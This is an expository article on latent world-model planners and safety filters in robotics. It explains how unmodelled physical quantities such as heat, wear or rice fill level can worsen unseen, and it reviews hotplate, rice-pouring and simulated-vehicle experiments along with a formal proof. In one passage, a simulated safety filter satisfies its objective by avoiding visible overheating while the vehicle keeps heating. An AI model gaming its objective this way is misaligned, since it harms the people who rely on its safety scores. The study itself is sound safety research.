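# Whether AI systems that optimise in a learned representation can degrade physical conditions they do not model

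## The argument and the parts of the system it concerns

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a set-up in which a real robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm's controller works from an ordinary colour camera. The picture shows where the pan is but very little about how hot the wax is, so the controller may leave the pan in place until the wax overheats.

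The controller belongs to a family of AI systems that choose actions by prediction. Such a system condenses its sensor readings into a learned summary, predicts how various actions would change that summary, and takes the actions whose predicted results score best. Training on data largely determines what the summary contains, since nobody specifies it in full. Some physical conditions are left out, plausibly including heat, wear on a joint or the level of a tank. The question is whether searching for good actions within the summary can damage the conditions it leaves out, and by what steps.

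### From camera image to action

V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner from Meta, is a convenient example because its parts are separate and fairly simple. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole path from image to movement.

The *observation* at time $t$, written $o_t$, is the sensor data, which here is one frame from a single colour camera and the position of the gripper. An *encoder* turns the frame into the *latent state* $z_t$, a block of unlabelled numbers. In V-JEPA 2-AC the block is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, which is more numbers than the frame has pixel values. The latent state is still a summary, because training makes the encoder keep some features of the scene and allows it to drop others.

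The *world model* takes $z_t$ and a proposed action $a_t$ and predicts the next latent state. Meta's researchers trained theirs on less than 62 hours of robot video. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives an imagined future several steps long, and the *written objective* scores that future. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result, the encoder turns the photograph into a goal latent $z_g$, and the score is a distance:

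$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:H}) = \lVert \hat{z}_{H} - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{z}_H$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after the $H$ actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$. Smaller is better.

The *planner* searches for the action sequence with the smallest distance. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random sequences, scores them, keeps the best few, draws a new batch clustered around those, and repeats this several times. The arm then carries out only the first *action* of the resulting sequence, a gripper movement of at most about 13 centimetres, and the system takes a new picture and plans again.

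Temperature could affect this loop only through the camera image. If a hot object and a cold one look the same to the camera, they give the same $z_t$, and every candidate plan gets the same score for both. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) call the set of all physical states that share one latent state a *fibre*. They write the encoder as a function $E(x)$ of the physical state $x$, which combines the camera and the network in one step. An *omitted quantity* is one that the latent state does not represent, so states that differ only in that quantity belong to the same fibre.

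Many encoders take in a history of observations and actions rather than one frame. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, write this as $z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history and $\theta$ the trained parameters, and stress that $z_t$ is a statistic of that history and need not equal the physical state. History helps when a hidden quantity leaves a trace over time. For example, an encoder can estimate a ball's speed from two frames but not from one.

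A system can also plan during training instead of searching at run time, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) show in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, generates imagined sequences with its world model, a learned reward predictor scores them, and training makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. At run time, the trained policy acts without searching. The word "planner" covers this form too, because the same summary and predictions shaped the policy's behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that such a policy can retain the biases of its imagined experience even when it no longer uses the world model.

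### The decision problem in symbols

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has a standard description of a decision problem: the Markov decision process. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) sets it out as six items:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, T, d_0, R, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ is the set of available actions. The transition model $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and $d_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state. $R(s,a)$ is the numerical reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

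A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the *return* is their discounted sum, $G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$. Dreamer 4 uses $\gamma = 0.997$, so a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one. A goal-reaching planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC roughly fits this definition if the only reward is the negative of the final distance to the goal and the sum stops after $H$ steps.

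The expected return depends on whose transitions produce the states. Let $T$ be the real ones and $\hat{T}$ the world model's. Then the *true return* and the *predicted return* of a policy are

$$J_{T}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{T},\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The planner can compute only the second expectation. In a latent planner, the states in that expectation are latent states, and the policy and the reward both take $z_t$ as input instead of $s_t$.

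Even the true return may not reflect the damage, because $R$ includes only what its designers wrote into it. Suppose the reward in the hotplate case is for holding the pan steady. The predicted and true returns can then be equal and as high as possible while the wax burns. Specification error, a gap between the reward and what the designers wanted, is therefore different from world-model error, a gap between prediction and outcome.

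### The numbered argument

With those parts in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The planner ranks plans only by what it computes from the latent state.
2. Plans that differ only in an omitted quantity therefore rank equal.
3. The plans it chooses, or the world's own dynamics, change that quantity for the worse.
4. People, or the system itself, depend on that quantity.

If all four hold, a planner working exactly as designed will damage something that matters, and its scores will not show the loss.

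Premise 1 describes several published systems. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner built on a ready-made image encoder and defines the planning cost solely as $\lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports two cases that illustrate this premise. In a simulated task with a cube, a change in the appearance of the images caused the planner to fail. When the experimenters restored the original appearance of the current and goal images for the first planning call only, without changing the physics, the run succeeded at step 21 of an allowed 50. In another run, the planner failed even though its search had already evaluated a plan that would have worked. Measured on the full physical state, the failed outcome was at a distance of 2.026 from the goal and the working alternative at 0.473. After encoding, the goal costs were 207.37 for the failure and 345.24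 for the success, so the physically worse outcome ranked as closer to the goal. Those costs came from encoding each plan's actual outcome, so a bad forecast cannot explain the reversal. The two cases establish that this happens but are too few to estimate how often.

Premise 1 is slightly too strong as worded, because some designs also limit or penalise the actions themselves. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, has its 13-centimetre cap. Such a cap restricts which plans are compared and may protect an omitted quantity by luck, but it contains no information about that quantity.

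Premise 2 follows from premise 1 by substitution, because if two plans lead to the same predicted latent states, any function of those states gives both the same number. Wang and colleagues make the matching point about the past, that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable needed for a safe choice. In practice, two plans will seldom differ only in an omitted quantity. If one of them leaves the pan a millimetre nearer the target, for example, the planner will choose it however much more heat it involves. "Rank equal" therefore somewhat understates the position, since the omitted quantity has zero weight in every trade-off the planner makes. A quantity can also be only partly omitted, as when wax visibly softens as it warms and so gives the encoder some information about temperature.

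The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which does not follow from the first two. A weight of zero on temperature pushes the search neither towards heat nor away from it. If the hotplate is off, premises 1, 2 and 4 still hold, but the wax is unharmed. Something else has to drive the quantity in a bad direction, and only examining the particular machine and its surroundings can show whether anything does.

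Mootz and colleagues make this more precise. A hidden quantity is harmless if safety does not depend on it. One that settles back by itself stays within a range, and a designer who knows that range can leave a margin for it. In their analysis, no function of the latent state can guarantee safety when the hidden quantity grows, leaves no trace in the latent state, and makes the situation worse without limit as it grows. Most omissions are presumably nothing like that, but they can still cause harm. The temperature of a pan on a hotplate, for example, eventually levels off, but it may well do so above the point at which the wax burns.

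Premise 4 is usually easy to check, and it rules out many candidates. For example, an encoder that ignores the colour of the laboratory wall omits a physical quantity that nobody needs. The clause about the system itself covers cases such as an arm that overheats its own motors. That damage eventually affects the planner's score too, perhaps too late for the planner to respond.

Three routes lead from an incomplete summary to harm:

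- The quantity drifts unnoticed, as in the linear systems of *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026), where a controller can bring the latent state to rest while the physical state grows without bound.
- The search uses the quantity up, because plans that score better on what the summary does contain happen to consume what it does not, as when faster movement wears out a joint.
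- The search acts on a false prediction, picking a plan because the world model is wrong about it; *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes how an optimiser keeps returning to action sequences for which the learned error is favourable.

These routes depend on the premises in different ways. Drift does not require pressure from the search, since the hotplate does the heating. Depletion requires a physical link between a higher score and the loss. False prediction can occur with nothing omitted, because the world model had too little data, and premise 2 then plays no part. An omission can also cause false prediction. For example, a model with no variable for battery charge may forecast a successful lift that the battery cannot power.

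### Where latent planners run today

Most published uses of these systems are in games, simulators and laboratories, and most are short. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists Dreamer among the models that learn latent dynamics for control, and V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel among those that plan without rendering future images. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after training only on recorded data. Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, where it grasped objects and moved them to new places, with ten trials per task. Kim and colleagues used a Dreamer model and another in the style of DINO-WM on a real arm. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested the newer V-JEPA 2.1 on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks and found that planning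 works only when the target lies close to the end of the imagined sequence. Replacing the world model with the simulator itself, a perfect predictor, did not remove the limit. The paper also found that the world model does help in a more modest role, choosing among actions that a separately trained robot policy proposes. Developers also use learned models to test policies rather than to plan. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, ran Google DeepMind's robot policies inside a video-generating model and compared the outcomes with more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately, though it put their success rates too low, and it exposed unsafe behaviour such as closing a laptop on a pair of scissors. Each episode lasted eight seconds and people scored the videos by eye, so such a test would probably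 miss a motor that overheats after an hour.

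## How physical quantities drop out of a learned representation

The wax temperature is missing from the camera-only controller's latent state mainly because an ordinary camera barely records it. A quantity can also drop out when the sensors record it well. Keeping it may not reduce the training loss, the number that training minimises. The quantity may have hardly varied in the training data, or it may change too slowly to make a difference within the time span that training covers. These causes need different repairs, because adding a thermal camera does not help if the encoder's training discards temperature, and a better loss cannot recover information that no sensor recorded.

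### Quantities the sensors do not record

Information about a physical quantity $q$ has to pass from the world to the observation, and from the observation to the latent state. Mutual information, written $I(q;o)$, measures how much knowing $o$ reduces the uncertainty about $q$. A standard theorem about such chains, the data-processing inequality, which Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, restate, gives

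$$I(q;z_t) \le I(q;o_t).$$

So no encoder, however large or well trained, can put more information about the temperature into the latent state than the observation contained.

If the encoder takes in a history, the whole history replaces $o_t$ in the inequality, which can make the quantity much easier to infer. For example, an encoder that records four minutes on the hotplate can support a fair guess at the temperature, as long as the plate's setting and the starting temperature do not vary much. Some uncertainty usually remains, and it may be too much for the decision at hand.

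### Quantities the training loss does not reward

Training adjusts the encoder's parameters to lower the loss. If encoding a quantity would not lower the loss, training does not favour including it in the latent state. The latent state may still include it by accident, but it then takes up capacity that could hold quantities that do lower the loss.

Under a reconstruction loss, a decoder redraws the camera image from the latent state, and the loss sums the errors over the pixels. The latent state therefore keeps whatever accounts for many pixels, whether or not it is useful. For example, missing a hairline crack in a bracket adds almost nothing to the loss, far less than getting a patterned tablecloth wrong.

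Pretrained visual features come from an encoder already trained on a large collection of images or video. The world model's developers usually freeze that encoder, so their own data and loss don't affect what it keeps. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) points out that this limits the representation to what the pretrained encoder can express.

Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, compared the two approaches directly. They trained world models on about 60,000 recorded demonstrations by one type of robot arm, changing only the encoder and the parts that connect it to the model. Three encoders came from reconstruction training and three were pretrained feature extractors. The reconstruction encoders did well on pixel fidelity, but the pretrained ones kept more information about which action the arm had taken and whether the task had succeeded. When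 a planner had to recover the actions behind a real four-step change, its error was between 0.42 and 0.52 with the pretrained encoders in their native form, and between 0.54 and 0.66 with the reconstruction encoders. The researchers also ran a robot policy inside each world model and had two other AI models judge the resulting videos. The policy succeeded 17% of the time with the weakest reconstruction encoder and 34% with V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained encoder, though another pretrained encoder, at 21%, did worse than the best reconstruction encoder, at 24%. The success rates are weaker evidence than the planning errors, because a policy can succeed inside a model for the wrong reasons. The results suggest that pretrained features keep more of what matters for moving objects, but not that they keep more physical information in general, because none of the tests measured heat, wear or charge.

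LeWorldModel, the system that Maes and colleagues built, uses neither approach. It learns its encoder and its world model together by predicting the next latent state, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

With the first term alone, an encoder could map every image to the same constant, which would make its predictions perfect but omit every physical quantity. The second term prevents this by pushing the distribution of latent states towards a bell shape in all directions. The encoder must therefore keep something that varies from image to image, but the term does not determine what.

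*MotionJEPA* (2026) added an unmoving wood texture to simulated tasks, then trained probes, which are small separate models that try to read a physical quantity from the frozen latent state. Strengthening the spreading term helped somewhat, but the moving parts of the scene were still harder to recover consistently than with losses that reward capturing change. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that adding one more prediction target to the loss made most physical quantities easier to read in every environment tested, using probes trained on 50,000 latent states. In one navigation task, a linear probe did worse after the change while a more flexible probe did better, so the latent state held more information about position but in a form that was harder for a linear probe to read. A planner that scores plans by plain distance between latent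 states may not benefit much from information in that form.

Training on reward or value discards the most, and does so on purpose. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for example, adds a further encoder on top of pretrained features specifically to suppress information that is irrelevant to the task. The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced. It reached superhuman play in three board games without having the rules, and set a record on 57 Atari video games. Its loss, in simplified notation, is

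$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big( e_k^{\text{reward}} + e_k^{\text{value}} + e_k^{\text{move}} \big) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The three errors measure how far the model's predicted reward, value and choice of move are from their targets at imagined step $k$. The last term only keeps the parameters small. No term compares the latent state with an image or the true state of the game, and Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the latent state need not match either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the approach as a task-relevant misspecification, in which the model stays correct about value even where it is wrong about observations.

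### Value equivalence and a two-variable example

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what such a model has to get right. Planning by value repeats one basic calculation, the Bellman update. Given a guess $v$ at how good each state is, the update for a policy $\pi$ produces a new guess by looking one step ahead:

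$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \big].$$

A model $\tilde{m}$, with its own rewards and transitions, gives its own version of the update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}$. Choose some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions, $\mathcal{V}$, on which to test the model. It is *value equivalent* to the real world on those two sets if both give the same update every time:

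$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}v = \mathcal{T}_{\pi}v \quad \text{whenever } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions to the two sets can only shrink the class of equivalent models, and that only the true model remains when the sets include all policies and all functions. With smaller sets, many false models also qualify. Grimm and colleagues treat MuZero as an instance of the value equivalence principle, "with some abuse of notation".

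*State abstraction* is the matching idea for states instead of models. An abstraction $\phi$ gives several states one label. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the reward-relevant version, known as model irrelevance or bisimulation. Two states $x_1$ and $x_2$ may share a label only if, for every action $a$ and every label $s$,

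$$R(x_1,a) = R(x_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{x \in \phi^{-1}(s)} P(x \mid x_1,a) = \sum_{x \in \phi^{-1}(s)} P(x \mid x_2,a).$$

States with the same label must earn the same reward and be equally likely to lead to each label. The set of states with label $s$, written $\phi^{-1}(s)$, is the fibre defined in the previous section.

A toy version of the hotplate fits the definitions. Its state has two variables: the pan's position, on or off the plate, and the pan's heat, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the planner leaves the pan where it is or moves it to the other position. The pan's heat then rises by one level, up to 3, if the pan is on the plate, and falls by one, down to 0, if it is off. Reward A is 1 whenever the pan is on the plate. The abstraction keeps the position and drops the heat.

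This abstraction is exact for reward A, because states with the same position earn the same reward and heat doesn't affect where the pan goes next. A model in which the heat never changes is value equivalent to the real world for every policy and every function of position. The real transition table has 16 combinations of state and action, each with 8 possible next states. Each row must sum to one, which leaves 112 free numbers. Value equivalence leaves 48 of these undetermined, all of which concern heat.

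Reward B is reward A with 10 subtracted at every step on which the heat is 3. The returns below are for a discount factor of 0.9 and a cold pan that starts on the plate.

| Plan | Return under A, predicted and real | Real return under B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pan on the plate | 10.0 | −62.9 |
| Lift it and put it back on alternate steps | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The best plan under A scores very badly under B. Giving the same planner reward B would not help, because "pan on the plate" is then worth either 1 or −9 and the latent state does not determine which. Heat stops at 3 in this example, but the definitions do not require an upper limit, so predictions can stay exact while an erased quantity worsens without bound. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, makes preserving near-optimal behaviour the first requirement of a good abstraction. Dropping heat fully satisfies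 that requirement for A but fails it badly for B, so the requirement protects only the quantities that the reward already includes.

Designers have good reasons for accepting this. A model with limited capacity has to leave something out. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments on small navigation, catching and balancing tasks, value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than models trained to predict every transition, especially when capacity was tight. Arumugam and Van Roy describe a system acting in many small worlds at once, where the $n$th world yields a reward of at most $1/n$, so it makes sense to learn the first few and ignore the rest. By that reasoning, an encoder that drops bearing wear because wear has almost no effect on the reward is compressing correctly.

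A model can also omit a resource without hurting the planner's performance. Jiang, Ke and van Hasselt (2023), in *Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration*, tested a planner on a game in which dipping a stone into a potion changes the stone and empties the potion. The planner's model left out the emptying, but the planner still earned near-optimal rewards, probably because the shortest route to a valuable stone seldom needs the same potion twice. If the game had rewarded dipping into the same potion repeatedly, the omission would presumably have lowered the planner's rewards.

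### Quantities that hardly vary in the training data

A training loss is an average over the recorded data. If a quantity has the same value throughout the data, an encoder can ignore it without increasing the loss, whatever the loss measures. The world model then makes predictions as though the quantity always had that value. For example, if the battery was full during every recorded lift, the data fit "the arm lifts the box" and "the arm lifts the box when charged" equally well.

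Whether a model learns to represent a physical quantity can depend on whether the experimenters vary it. In Kim and colleagues' rice task, a robot tilts an opaque bottle, which was empty in half of the 650 training runs. If the experimenters had filled it every time, a given tilt would always have led to the same spill, and no loss could have rewarded a model for representing how full the bottle was.

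The theory also requires training data that cover the situations a policy visits. Tomar and colleagues prove that planning over a good abstraction is close to optimal if a finite constant $C$ bounds the ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often the training data contain it. The possible error grows with the square root of $C$. When a policy enters situations absent from the data, no such constant exists and the theorem does not apply. Maes and colleagues informally set a similar condition, allowing training recordings of unskilled behaviour provided that they "sufficiently cover the environment dynamics".

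MuZero shows the effect of narrow data on a trained system. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that its learned model evaluates unseen policies poorly, which limits how much further planning can improve on the learned policy. Part of the search procedure compensates by steering towards actions where the model is more accurate, which works to the extent that the system keeps to familiar behaviour.

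A pretrained encoder is a partial exception, because its pretraining data may include rust and worn tyres even if the robot's own recordings do not. Broader training data could help in the same way, at least for quantities that the sensors record.

### Quantities that change too slowly

Models are also trained on short windows of time. MuZero's model predicted only five steps ahead during training. Nilaksh and colleagues' models took two past frames as input and predicted eight future ones. If a joint wears out over six months, its condition does not measurably change within such a window and hardly affects what happens there.

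Systems that learn values can account for effects somewhat further ahead, because a value is an estimate of all later reward. MuZero's value targets include rewards from beyond the five imagined steps. But a value can reflect a slow quantity only if that quantity eventually affects the reward, and discounting shrinks the effect. At three steps a second, an hour is 10,800 steps. With Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, a loss of reward an hour later has less than $10^{-14}$ times the weight of the same loss now.

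Developers can make each training sequence cover more time if they know which slow changes the model needs to capture. Kim and colleagues recorded their wax data at 15 frames a second but kept only 3 a second, to match the slow heating of the wax. Each 64-step training sequence then covered about 21 seconds instead of about 4. But when they trained the controller inside the world model, the simulated sequences were at most 16 steps long, or a little over 5 seconds.

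A learned representation can retain a quantity that changes slowly. A worn tyre, for example, looks worn in a single frame. A loss based on predicting latent states can even favour things that never move, because they are the easiest to predict, and the wood texture in *MotionJEPA* is a plausible example. A slow quantity is most likely to be dropped when neither its level nor its rate of change affects anything the loss measures within the window.

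### The wax experiment

Kim and colleagues tested what a safety controller does when the latent state lacks the quantity that safety depends on. In the hotplate set-up, the wax had to stay at or below 72°C. Besides the ordinary camera, there was an infrared camera on the arm's wrist, which was sensitive to temperatures from 57°C to 77°C and also supplied the "safe" and "unsafe" training labels. The researchers trained Dreamer world models on 180 recordings of a person steering the arm straight up and down.

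On top of each world model they trained a *safety filter*, which stands between an ordinary controller and the arm. A classifier $\ell(z)$ gives a positive score to safe latent states and a negative one to unsafe ones. A second learned function estimates the worst score the system will meet after action $a$ if it then behaves as safely as it can:

$$Q(z,a) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\}.$$

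When $Q$ for the ordinary controller's next action is 0.3 or lower, the filter replaces that action with the one that has the highest $Q$. In the test, the ordinary controller left the pan on the plate, so only the filter could save the wax.

The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. With so few trials, the second filter's true lift rate could be anywhere from 4% to 39%, still far below the first filter's range of 80% to 100%. Some of the 17 failures may not have involved burnt wax, because a trial also ended when the model's own classifier reported a failure.

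The design rules out some of the other causes. The researchers passed the classifier's error back through the entire world model, so the training loss rewarded keeping temperature information. The temperature varied in the data, and they had matched the frame rate to the heating. The sensor is therefore the most likely cause.

To measure what each sensor contributes, Kim and colleagues estimated the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$:

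$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty after. $H(Y \mid X)$ can't be computed directly, so the error of a linear probe trained to predict the label from the encoded observation is used in its place. This gives a lower bound on the information. Dividing by $H(Y)$ puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary camera scored 0.221, infrared 0.801, and the two together 0.853.

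Plain accuracy hides most of this difference, at 87% for the ordinary camera and 97% for infrared. Most moments in the recordings are safe, so a probe that nearly always predicts "safe" is usually right. When both classes count equally, accuracy for the ordinary camera drops to 63%, not far above guessing.

The diagnostic has limits. A low score may mean that the information is present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probe also uses single observations, while the Dreamer model accumulates a history. For wax, the researchers kept only 4 of their 40 recordings for evaluation. Because the method needs a label for the quantity in question, it can confirm only omissions that someone already suspects.

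The camera-only filter intervened, on average before the wax reached the limit, but the action it substituted left the pan on the plate. Its world model mispredicted the consequences of lifting the pan, which would make the filter less likely to choose that action. For one recorded lift that was safe, the model predicted a violation. Over 16-step predictions, the two world models disagreed in a minority of cases, and in 90% of those the camera-only model classified a safe outcome as unsafe.

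### The rice experiment

In the second task a robot tilted the opaque bottle over a plate, and more than five visible grains counted as a failure. One world model used only the camera, while the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger, which can detect whether the bottle is heavy. Both followed the DINO-WM design, with pretrained features.

The camera was almost perfect at recognising a spill that had already happened, scoring 0.962 on the mutual-information scale against 0.221 for touch. But when forecasting spills in 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. The model with touch made that mistake once. A designer who relied on the mutual-information score alone would have removed the touch sensor, even though it made spills predictable.

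Kim and colleagues distinguish an *estimation gap* from a *prediction gap*. Both come from an omitted quantity. An estimation gap exists when the observations are not enough to determine whether the system is violating the safety constraint now, as with the wax, where the safety of the present state depends on temperature. A prediction gap exists when a failure is plain once it occurs but cannot be reliably forecast from the observations, as with the bottle, where the effect of the next action depends on the amount of rice.

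### A vehicle that stops in the hot region

The paper's appendix adds a simulation in which the researchers knew the true heat at every moment. A small vehicle drives on a plane with a hot disc in the middle. The vehicle's heat rises inside the disc and falls outside it, and a level above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as failure. In the infrared images, a hotter vehicle is brighter. In the ordinary images, the vehicle looks the same at every temperature while it is on the disc, but if it drives off too hot, it looks burnt from then on. Kim and colleagues trained a safety filter on each kind of world model and started the vehicle on the disc, cold and stationary.

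With infrared, the vehicle accelerated off the disc before it overheated, but without it the vehicle stayed where it was. In the ordinary images, failure appears only after the vehicle leaves the disc, so staying put reliably avoids any latent state that the classifier labels unsafe. The filter thus met its training objective by avoiding visible signs of overheating, while the vehicle kept heating up. The appendix illustrates this behaviour without giving a failure rate, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often it occurs. A similar association might explain why the camera-only wax model predicted that lifting would end in failure, though the hardware experiment does not test that.

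Aggregate scores did little to reveal the problem here either. On a combined measure of classification quality where 1 is perfect, the latent state without infrared scored 0.914, compared with 0.981 with it.

The simulation also shows how to handle a quantity that changes slowly. By the published equations, heat rises by only 0.0015 per step, so a cold vehicle would need more than 500 steps on the disc to fail, and no training run lasted more than 100. The data still contain failures because the researchers started the runs at random heat levels, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with a real gearbox.

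### Two remedies and their costs

For the wax, the researchers trained a third world model that received only the ordinary image but had to reconstruct both the ordinary and the infrared image. Once trained, the model did not need the infrared camera. The system using the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The extra training did not make the camera better at sensing heat. The mutual-information score was 0.15, no higher than before, as expected from the data-processing inequality. The training did improve the prediction of consequences. The combined score for 16-step forecasts rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received infrared directly. In effect, the filter had learned that lifting cools the wax, but not how hot the wax was. Kim and colleagues could not separate the contribution of a better latent state from that of better dynamics.

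It therefore intervened earlier and less consistently. When it intervened, the infrared image of the wax had an average brightness of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.21, against a limit of 0.75. The filter using infrared intervened at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The test did not penalise early intervention, because leaving the pan in place always ended in failure and lifting it at any moment before that counted as a success. In a kitchen, a robot that takes the pan off too soon would fail to melt the wax.

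For the rice, the researchers kept the world model unchanged and adjusted the threshold at which the controller stops a pour. They recorded the predicted failure probabilities for 50 real spills and used a statistical method called conformal prediction to pick a threshold meant to let through about 12% of spilling actions. The guarantee holds only on average, and only if later pours resemble the recorded ones. The model with touch needed a threshold of 0.24, while the camera-only model underestimated the risk of spills so much that its threshold had to be lowered to 0.02.

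In a further 50 trials with a full bottle, both controllers allowed 14% of the pours, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the controller with touch allowed 60% and the camera-only controller allowed 18%. The camera-only controller treated full and empty bottles almost alike because an opaque bottle looks the same either way. Calibration limited its spills by making it refuse most pours, including harmless ones.

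## How an omitted quantity can worsen while the model's predictions stay exact

In the wax experiment, the camera-only world model did not include temperature and also mispredicted what lifting the pan would do, so the experiment leaves open whether perfect predictions would have been enough to ensure safety. Mootz and colleagues answer this with a system small enough to solve by hand. Its latent model makes no errors and its safety check passes at every moment, yet the physical state becomes increasingly unsafe, without limit.

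### One visible variable and one hidden one

The physical state consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_1 = c\,x_2 + u,$$

and the second at the rate

$$\dot{x}_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1.$$

A dot means the rate of change over time, and $u$ is the action. The encoder keeps only the first number, so $z = x_1$. Each fibre contains every state with a given $x_1$, whatever its $x_2$.

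For example, let $x_1$ be the load on a battery and $x_2$ how far its temperature is above normal. Then $b$ is how strongly the load heats the battery, $a$ is how fast the excess heat dies away, and $c$ is how much the heat affects the load. If $a$ is negative, the excess heat generates more heat, as in a lithium cell in thermal runaway.

True safety depends on both numbers:

$$h(x) = (1 - x_1) - \ell\,x_2, \qquad \ell > 0.$$

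The state is safe when $h$ is zero or more, and $\ell$ is the weight of the hidden variable. A safety filter that works from $z$ cannot compute $h$. It uses a *latent barrier* instead, a function $\phi(z)$ whose value stands in for the level of safety. Mootz and colleagues call $\phi$ a *certificate* if it never overstates true safety, so that $\phi(E(x)) \le h(x)$ for every state $x$ the system can reach. Because $\phi$ has only one value on each fibre, that value can be no higher than the safety of the worst reachable state there:

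$$\phi(z) \le \inf\{\,h(x) : E(x) = z,\ x \text{ reachable}\,\}.$$

### Two runs with the same latent history

For the proof, set $c = 0$, make $a$ negative, and let the controller do nothing, so that $u = 0$ at all times. Then $x_1$ never changes. Start two runs at $x_1 = 0$. In the first, $x_2$ also starts at 0, nothing ever moves, and $h$ stays at 1. In the second, $x_2$ starts at some positive value $g_0$, which gives

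$$x_2(t) = g_0\,e^{|a|t}, \qquad h(t) = 1 - \ell\,g_0\,e^{|a|t}.$$

In the second run, the safety value $h$ falls below zero and keeps falling without limit, but $z$ and $u$ stay at 0 throughout both runs. A certificate would need a single number $\phi(0)$ no higher than any value $h$ takes in the second run, and no such number exists.

A small initial excess $g_0$ helps very little. With $a = -1$, $\ell = 0.5$ and $g_0 = 0.01$, safety reaches zero after about 5.3 units of time. Making $g_0$ ten times smaller delays this by only 2.3 units.

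The prediction error is zero throughout. With $c = 0$, the latent state obeys $\dot{z} = u$ exactly, and a world model can learn this rule without representing $x_2$. The obvious latent barrier, $1 - z$, stays at 1 in both runs. It overstates true safety by $\ell x_2$, which grows in the second run.

A run-time monitor of latent states and actions would not help either, even if it used their entire history. That history is the same in both runs, so the monitor must give the same output for both, although one is safe and the other is not. This applies to a check on prediction error, a classifier trained on latent states, and a recurrent network that processes the full history. Distinguishing the runs requires new information, such as a thermometer reading or the output of an encoder that keeps $x_2$.

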